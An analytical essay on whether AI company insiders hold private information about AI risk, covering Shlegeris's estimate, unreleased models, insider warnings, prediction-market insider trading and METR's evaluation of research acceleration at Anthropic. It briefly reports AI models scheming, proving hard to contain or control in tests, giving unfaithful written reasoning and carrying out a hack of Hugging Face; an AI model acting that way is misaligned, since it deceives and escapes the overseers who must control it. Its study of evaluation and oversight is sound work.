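Private information from inside AI companies could still explain part of the gap between high and low risk estimates, because neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 project gave participants access to it. In *How useful is the information you get* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris tried to quantify how much of this information an AI company's employees have.

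Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared having a job at a leading AI company, with the usual access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know some months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

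Shlegeris isn't very sure of this figure. It is his judgement of how useful the information is, not a measure of how accurately insiders forecast. It also applies to him, an unusually well-connected outsider who talks to AI company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks of important secrets. A professor or civil servant who relies on published papers would probably need to see further into the future to catch up.

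The best score on an index of AI progress from the research organisation Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2.5-month lead is worth about 2.9 points. OpenAI's o3 model scored 4.4 points more than o1, which came out four months earlier, so the insider would be ahead by about two thirds of that improvement.

### What employees find out first

Shlegeris thinks the most important private information concerns how companies make their models safe. Employees know which alignment problems come up in training, how the company deals with them and how it prevents misuse. Outsiders know very little, for example, about how leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Such details could help people judge whether a future model might scheme, that is, pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Employees can also watch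 how colleagues react to signs of trouble and judge who would decide well under pressure, which is hard to see from outside even though it isn't secret.

How a company trains its models and handles alignment problems bears more directly on danger than anything else its employees learn. Some employees whom Shlegeris knows changed their views on misalignment risk moderately after learning this private information, while others told him it made no great difference. He doesn't say whether those who changed their views became more worried or less.

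Inside evidence that raised the odds of catastrophe only moderately would not explain the widest gaps between estimates. If it tripled the odds, an outsider at 1% would move only to 2.9%. An outsider would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 25 to move from 1% to 20%, and by about 208 to move from 0.12% to 20%, the two medians at the end of the 2023 project.

Shlegeris ranks knowledge of new models' capabilities second. Here the delays are easier to measure. He gives the first two cases below, and Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the other two:

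| Model | What insiders had | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A model that had finished pretraining, the long first stage of training | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early version, under the name Q* | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | A version good enough to send to outside testers | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An early version for use inside Anthropic | 6 weeks |

OpenAI's o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas, so knowing about it ten months early was valuable. The later delays are shorter, which Shlegeris attributes to competition, since a company that holds back a finished model risks losing its lead. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that their makers appear to have used before releasing them. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected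 partners, so outsiders who could not use the model could still learn roughly what it could do.

Early access doesn't always bring understanding. The public reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was much better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected.

Secret algorithms come last in Shlegeris's ranking. He doubts that companies have many, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones. Some past secrets did matter. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the rule. Knowing it would have helped outsiders predict progress. OpenAI also kept quiet about training models to reason step by step, partly because it wrongly believed its rivals already knew. Both secrets are now public. Shlegeris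 thinks most of what people know about misalignment risk doesn't depend on such details.

No employee has all the private information. Companies restrict some of it to particular teams, and Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge covers somewhat more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows. Employees also learn about rival companies mainly through rumour, much as he does. But his comparison leaves out that employees can run their own experiments on a new model, which may teach them more than reading about someone else's.

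### What happens if companies keep their best models

A company far ahead of its competitors would have less reason to release its best model quickly. Shlegeris therefore expects the information gap to shrink in the near term, but thinks it may become much larger if one company's AI speeds up that company's research. Delaney and colleagues add that such a company may not want to sell a model that would speed up its competitors' research too. Measurements at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research there.

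Many researchers expect companies to hold models back. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twenty gave clear answers on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten said no, four said yes, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention.

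The main arguments were about money. One former employee suggested that $100,000 of computing power might produce research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using a model itself than by renting it out. A startup founder replied, in effect, that companies that need another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing revenue, so they can't keep their models to themselves.

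A lead of 2.5 months would also matter more if progress sped up. At twice the current rate, it would equal 5.8 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 2.9. By the time outsiders had studied one model, insiders might be making decisions about a very different one. If a company never released a model, outsiders might never learn some of what its employees knew.

Events since May suggest that the gap in knowledge of capabilities has grown. On 10 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

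In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, again by an unreleased version of Claude. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait any longer. So he had known about the proof for some time. If both results came from the same model, Anthropic had used it for more than three months without releasing it.

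These events don't refute Shlegeris's estimate, which covers much more than access to models. Anthropic had told the public in August that it had a powerful unreleased model, and it had published the mathematics. Insiders also did not clearly foresee what would happen next. Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have been right about the techniques, but nothing in the announcement suggested that a proof by other means was about three months away.

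New laws give outsiders some of the missing information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally. But three months is longer than the lead Shlegeris estimates, and companies have wide discretion over what to include. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

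### Two warnings from insiders

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, the adequacy of their protective measures and the levels of risk. They also wrote that companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and that confidentiality agreements kept employees from disclosing it themselves.

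The signatories wanted companies to let employees criticise them over risk without threatening money the employees had already earned. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If those routes failed, the signatories said, companies should not punish anyone who published confidential information about risk.

The letter demanding a right to warn is fairly good evidence that companies had private information about danger, because the signatories had worked there and seven of them gave their names. But it contains no test results, probabilities or accounts of internal incidents, so a reader can't tell how alarming the information was. Employees who found the information reassuring would have had little reason to sign. An outsider could reasonably have supported all the letter's demands without changing their risk estimate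 much.

Shlegeris's low figure is consistent with the letter. The signatories described what companies know, while he estimated how much a single employee learns beyond what a well-connected outsider hears.

In the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) claims that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to how the models reached their answers. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

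This is more informative than the 2024 letter because it indicates which way the private evidence points. Outsiders can also check part of it. The Riemann proof supports the claim about capabilities, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that there was a problem. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

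However, the sources described the tests only in general terms. To judge how much to revise a risk estimate, an outsider would need to know which models failed, how often they failed, and how often released models fail the same tests. If released models fail just as often, the results add little to what the public already knows. The outsider would also need to know how many employees saw the same results and were not alarmed.

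Two dozen sources from the same few workplaces may also have heard about the same tests, so they count for far fewer than two dozen independent reports. Some of what they told Mills was argument rather than private evidence. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", a prediction an outsider could make without seeing any internal test.

A model can be unsafe to release without being likely to cause human extinction. Criminals might use it to break into computers, for example. The report therefore gives outsiders a good reason to raise their estimates of harm from the next generation of models, but a weaker reason to adopt an insider's estimate of a 10% or 20% chance of extinction.

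Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that insiders' views come partly from things other than private information. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former employee said that people at the companies had seen several years of progress disprove one objection after another. Most of that progress became public within months, so academics could have drawn the same lesson. Participants also said that people who already believed in rapid progress tended to leave universities for AI companies.

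### What insiders bet on

Prediction markets can show private information more directly, because people can make money by betting on what they know. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

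OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired article reporting that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious bets from 60 accounts on events involving OpenAI since March 2023. Suspicious trades concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

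In the largest case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in May 2026 that it had charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). No court has yet tested the allegations. According to Fortune (2026), one of the bets was that the musician d4vd would be the year's most searched person, when market prices implied a chance near zero.

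Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account won 22 of 23 bets on Google's search rankings and had earlier made over $150,000 on the launch window of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. If all 23 had been even bets, someone guessing at random would win at least 22 about once in 350,000 attempts. When a trader bets on many questions that are soon settled, their record can give us reason to suspect that they have evidence we haven't seen.

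A few large wins are weak evidence that a trader has inside information, because among thousands of traders, some will look well informed through luck alone. After The New York Times raised questions about one trader's winning bets on US Senate elections, Abrams (2026) examined the trader's wider history in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* and found that it suggested other explanations.

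Insiders have also bet on public warnings about AI. On 20 May 2023, a user of Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, opened a market on whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders quickly pushed the probability down from 50% to 10%. Then people who knew about a forthcoming statement began to buy. Some had seen the text, the list of signatories and the planned date. The statement's organisers feared a leak and asked the market's creator to delete the market, but it stayed up.

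On 30 May the organisers published the statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several outsiders had worked out from the trading that it was coming. But the market price had stayed well below the probability that the insiders' knowledge justified, partly because a few insiders had agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying cheaply. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, yet lost play money by betting that the statement would come after May.

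Release dates suit this kind of trading because an insider may know the date the company has chosen, everyone will agree on whether the company kept to it, and winners get their money within days or weeks. Nobody at an AI company has comparable knowledge of whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Even if somebody did, a market price would reveal it badly. Suppose a share that pays $1 in 2050 if such a catastrophe has happened costs 5 cents today, and the opposite share costs 95 cents. A sceptic who is certain that there will be no catastrophe could buy the opposite share and turn 95 cents into $1 over 24 years, a return of about 0.2% a year. Most savings accounts pay more, so the sceptic has little reason to correct a price that is much too high. Worried traders would collect their winnings in the middle of a catastrophe, when there might be nobody able to pay them. A bet on extinction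 could never pay a winner, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe.

Markets on nearer events could reveal more about danger. Traders could bet on whether a company will report a serious safety incident by June, or delay a model because it failed a safety test. An employee might well know the answer early. But OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information in such markets, and there is good reason to keep that rule, because an employee who had bet on an incident would profit by letting it happen.

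## What changed when evaluators were let inside Anthropic?

A suspicious bet shows that somebody has private information, but it rarely shows what that information is. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic allowed a more direct look by letting staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, study its internal data. METR then published its conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Several outside forecasters had already said what they expected this kind of evidence to show, so the episode amounts to a natural experiment in partial disclosure.

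The experiment allows a test, the convergence criterion, based on which group changes its estimates when hidden evidence comes out. If the insiders had better evidence, the outsiders should do most of the moving, towards the estimates that insiders gave earlier. If the insiders were biased, the evidence should give outsiders little reason to move, and honest insiders should move towards the outsiders' estimates instead.

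Let *i* be the insider's earlier estimate, *o* the outsider's estimate before the disclosure and *o′* the outsider's estimate after it. The share of the gap that the outsider has closed is

(*o′* − *o*) / (*i* − *o*)

A share of 1 means the outsider moved all the way to the insider's estimate, and a negative share means the outsider moved away from it. The insider's estimate must date from before the disclosure, because otherwise insiders could adjust it afterwards and claim to have been right.

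### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The team could see test scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees first got access to each model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that these dates put released and unreleased models on one timeline, which nobody can do by watching product launches. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

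Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025:

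| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using hidden evidence too | About 2 times |

The 95% interval covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

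The figure of 1.4 reflects a different doubt, that the index understated how fast Anthropic's older models were improving. Suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 15, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the older models were really improving by 11 points a year, the true acceleration is only about 1.4. METR thought this was possible, but it also said the higher figure could be right if Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

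Data on unreleased models changed the benchmark estimate only modestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had already published a figure of about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The data mattered mainly because they made a lasting change in the trend look more likely. From public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace.

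METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

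### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks.

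Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis, but they cannot examine the reasons for the 80% guess or check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That finding matters at least as much for forecasting 2027. Seeing the evidence might not settle these questions. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

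There are reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR had also criticised Anthropic before, in a review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative.

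METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### The August report in two versions

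In August, Anthropic had published its own estimate in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models it had on 15 July, including one, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI. The company also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement.

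METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

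The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But it would also have been accurate if the figure were 1.3, which is close to what some outsiders already believed, so it gave them no reason to change their minds. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

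Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. The company must treat AI as having dramatically accelerated research once progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after the date in question, which is longer than the 2.5-month lead that Buck Shlegeris estimated for employees.

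Wendy Hall's suspicion that AI companies exaggerate for publicity does not fit this case. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster progress might have attracted investors, yet its public statement gave a weaker impression of the speed-up than its private one. This better fits Jacob Coxon's account, in which insiders soften in public what they say in private. However, Coxon was writing about fears of catastrophe, while the August wording was about the speed of progress.

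### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known in April 2025 for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. That December, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that improvements to the group's model had moved its forecast later by roughly three to five years. According to a comment on sorenj's LessWrong page, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, said around the same time that he now expected it to take longer.

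In August 2026 Kokotajlo still expected advanced AI sooner than his colleagues did. He gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with only its AIs than with only the best human researchers in the world.

The group reversed direction five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development a great deal. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

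They took METR to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, a direct application of Bayes' rule. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out many futures in which AI was gaining speed fastest. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

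Filtering simulations this way treats METR's estimate as correct, which is a strong assumption because METR itself called the estimate highly uncertain. Suppose the large speed-up is real in 40 of 1,000 possible situations, and METR would detect it in 32 of them. If METR would also mistakenly report a large speed-up in 10% of the other 960, there would be 96 false reports, and METR's report should raise the probability from 4% to only 25%. If METR's false-report rate is 2%, there would be about 19 false reports, and the probability should rise to 63%. Readers could better judge which error rate is closer to the truth if they could see the hidden evidence.

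Lifland and colleagues' model had given this result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their forecasts for 2027 therefore rest partly on a model that had just failed an important test, although the simpler extrapolations do not depend on all of its assumptions.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company itself had said that it might soon do so. Cotra then worked out how much faster individual researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

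- An AI system's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays the same, results increase with the square root of labour. Researchers must then do 4 to 9 times as much work.
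- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be nearer 10.

The same arithmetic in reverse shows why many outsiders had expected much less. In July Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's public statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues disagreed with him. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of the square root of two, or 41%, and overall progress by only 20% to 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 15% to 30% this year. So an outsider could have accepted Kwa's minimum figure and still been surprised by METR's.

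The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he wrote that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which anyone could follow without access to a company.

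Mowshowitz made only minor changes in response to METR's report because he already expected very rapid progress. The researcher Ege Erdil stayed unpersuaded because he expected slower progress. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

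### Did the outsiders move towards the insiders?

On the size of the speed-up, they did. An outsider who expected progress to be 1.2 times as fast because of AI, and who now accepts 1.7, has closed about two thirds of the distance to the 1.97 in Anthropic's private report:

(1.7 − 1.2) / (1.97 − 1.2) = 0.65

The insiders did not have to lower their estimate to agree with the evaluators. Anthropic had already written in the private report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so 1.7 is well within what Anthropic expected. The direction is clear, but the calculation is rough because the three figures come from different months and methods.

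The evaluators' change of mind is better evidence than their readers'. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the visit either. After seeing evidence that readers cannot see, most of them came close to the insiders' view. METR had 11 weeks with the company's data, which gave it a good chance to notice if Anthropic's staff were fooling themselves about their speed.

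Outsiders could also have revised their estimates earlier. Mowshowitz argues that people at the companies had been saying publicly for months that progress was accelerating, so anyone who needed METR's report to believe them had already made a mistake. This follows Aumann's reasoning that an insider's sincere estimate should count for something even when outsiders can't see the evidence behind it. But outsiders had reason to discount what they heard. When Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos had made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that, if true, this would radically change the forecast for advanced AI, and asked for a third party to interview the staff. METR's visit roughly met that request, and much of what it contributed may have been credibility rather than new facts.

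Public evidence makes the result harder to interpret. Lifland and colleagues compared their new forecasts with those from mid-August, not with what they believed the day before METR published, and AI advanced a great deal in between. Patel's revision rested largely on mathematics. Revenue had also shown signs of faster growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Part of this increase came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year all along, so a larger share can raise the industry's average growth rate even if no company grows faster than before.

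The forecasters also influenced one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own revision, and Mowshowitz quoted Cotra at length. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. An outsider should read most of these revisions as responses to one report.

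Selection bias adds to the problem, because someone whose forecast doesn't change has little reason to write an essay about it. A panel such as the Forecasting Research Institute's would give a fairer count if all its members had answered the same questions just before METR published and again just after.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates for AI later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. This counts against the simple explanation that it always finds a reason to expect AI sooner. The swings don't show that it overreacts, either, because the belief-movement test doesn't apply to expected dates.

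On balance, the disclosure supports the view that Anthropic's employees had real private information about the speed of AI research. It supports their estimate of the present speed-up much better than it supports any date in 2027. METR measured the present speed-up, though with a wide margin of error. A 2027 date depends on whether the acceleration continues, and forecasters who have read the same report still differ by more than a decade.

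### Why agreement about speed can widen the gap over danger

METR's main report did not estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. That description makes sense only for someone who already thinks that advanced AI is dangerous and that its early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

Suppose two people both raise their probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 from 30% to 70%. One thinks that such a system would lead to catastrophe 2% of the time, and the other thinks 40%. If that is the only danger they consider, their risk estimates change as follows:

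| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried forecaster | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| More worried forecaster | 12% | 28% |
| Gap in percentage points | 11.4 | 26.6 |

They have the same evidence about speed and have updated on it in the same way. The second estimate is still 20 times the first, but the gap in percentage points has more than doubled.

Lifland and colleagues' warning about danger also depends on a premise about alignment. They wrote that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely bad. METR's report does not test that premise, so a reader could accept every number in the report and still reject it.

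METR's published conclusion about danger was more reassuring. After seeing the private risk report and much other non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. That conclusion covers existing models, not the ones that faster research might produce, so it neither supports nor contradicts an estimate of 10% for the next decade.

The evaluators also looked much less deeply into alignment than into speed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from it. During the longer visit, METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached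 any conclusion.

A later visit could go further, because Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It proposes to track how much of its research is done by AI, how it divides its computing power and how well people oversee its AI agents. Evidence about oversight would be the most directly relevant to danger, particularly if outsiders and employees recorded in advance how often they expected oversight to fail.

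## Which biases could produce the same estimates?

METR's visit supported what Anthropic's staff believed about the speed of their research, but it did not test what they believe about danger. A high or low estimate of danger could still come from bias. Almost everyone who gives an AI risk estimate has an employer, a career or a circle of friends that might influence it, so an accusation of bias is easy to make. It helps only if the bias predicts something that private information does not.

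### Biases that push estimates up

People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. If that explains why safety staff give high estimates of AI risk, new recruits should be about as worried on their first day as their colleagues. If staff instead learn something alarming at work, they should arrive with ordinary estimates and become more worried later. An employer could test this by asking each recruit for an estimate on arrival and again a year later. The second survey should include people who have left, since those who learn something reassuring may move to other work.

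Selection can distort surveys even more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 experts put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30% of the first group and only 3% of the second reply to a survey, there will be 30 answers of 20% and 27 answers of 1%. The median answer will be 20%, although nine in ten experts put the risk at 1%. If selection caused the high median, it should fall as more people reply, so researchers can compare those who answered at once with those who needed reminders or payment. If private information caused it, there is no reason to expect that fall, unless better-informed people also reply sooner. This bias could have greatly affected Field's survey on familiarity with safety arguments, which had a response rate of about 10%.

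Colleagues may also copy one another. In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the actors' answer about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write down their own in private. At an AI company, conformity and shared private information would both make estimates similar. When people answer privately before hearing anyone else's estimate, their answers should spread out if conformity was the cause, but still agree if they have all seen the same alarming test result.

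Experts can give high estimates even when they answer anonymously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three anonymous rounds, to reduce conformity and the influence of status. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The definition of catastrophe included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is far milder than extinction. The experts also saw one another's answers between rounds, so some may still have moved towards the majority. Even assuming extra precautions, they put all 24 risks above 5%, which looks more like a general tendency to worry, or a low bar for catastrophe, than separate evidence about each risk.

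Financial motives could also raise estimates. Customers and investors value powerful AI, so warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. If companies exaggerate for this reason, they should make stronger claims in public than in private. Anthropic did the reverse in August, when its public report gave a weaker impression of the speed-up than the private version. Financial motives are also a better explanation for exaggerated claims about AI's capabilities than for predictions of extinction, which attract regulators as well as investors.

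### Biases that push estimates down

AI companies also gain from playing down danger, since alarm can bring regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. An employee who concludes that their work endangers everyone may feel obliged to give up a large salary and valuable shares. If this keeps employees' estimates low, the estimates should rise after they resign or sell their shares, even if they have learned nothing new. Estimates that are low because of reassuring private information should not change just because someone leaves.

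The way a company gathers evidence can also bias its estimates downward. In February 2026 Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey's design. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50% within three months, so staff who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as those who thought it was 49%. One table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

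Five people chose a more alarming answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think that the company pressed the five hard. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the 11 people who gave reassuring answers. If two of them had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Checking only the alarming answers can change a survey's result only by making it more reassuring.

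Sceptics outside the companies may rely too much on the past. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that hasn't happened in *n* years has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, so the rule puts the chance of extinction at about 1 in 300,000 a year, or 0.025% by 2100. If we count only the four years since ChatGPT came out in 2022, the chance for next year is 1 in 6. Neither figure is a credible estimate of AI risk, because the first assumes that the yearly risk is the same with advanced AI as it was in the Stone Age, and the second leaves out nearly all the evidence.

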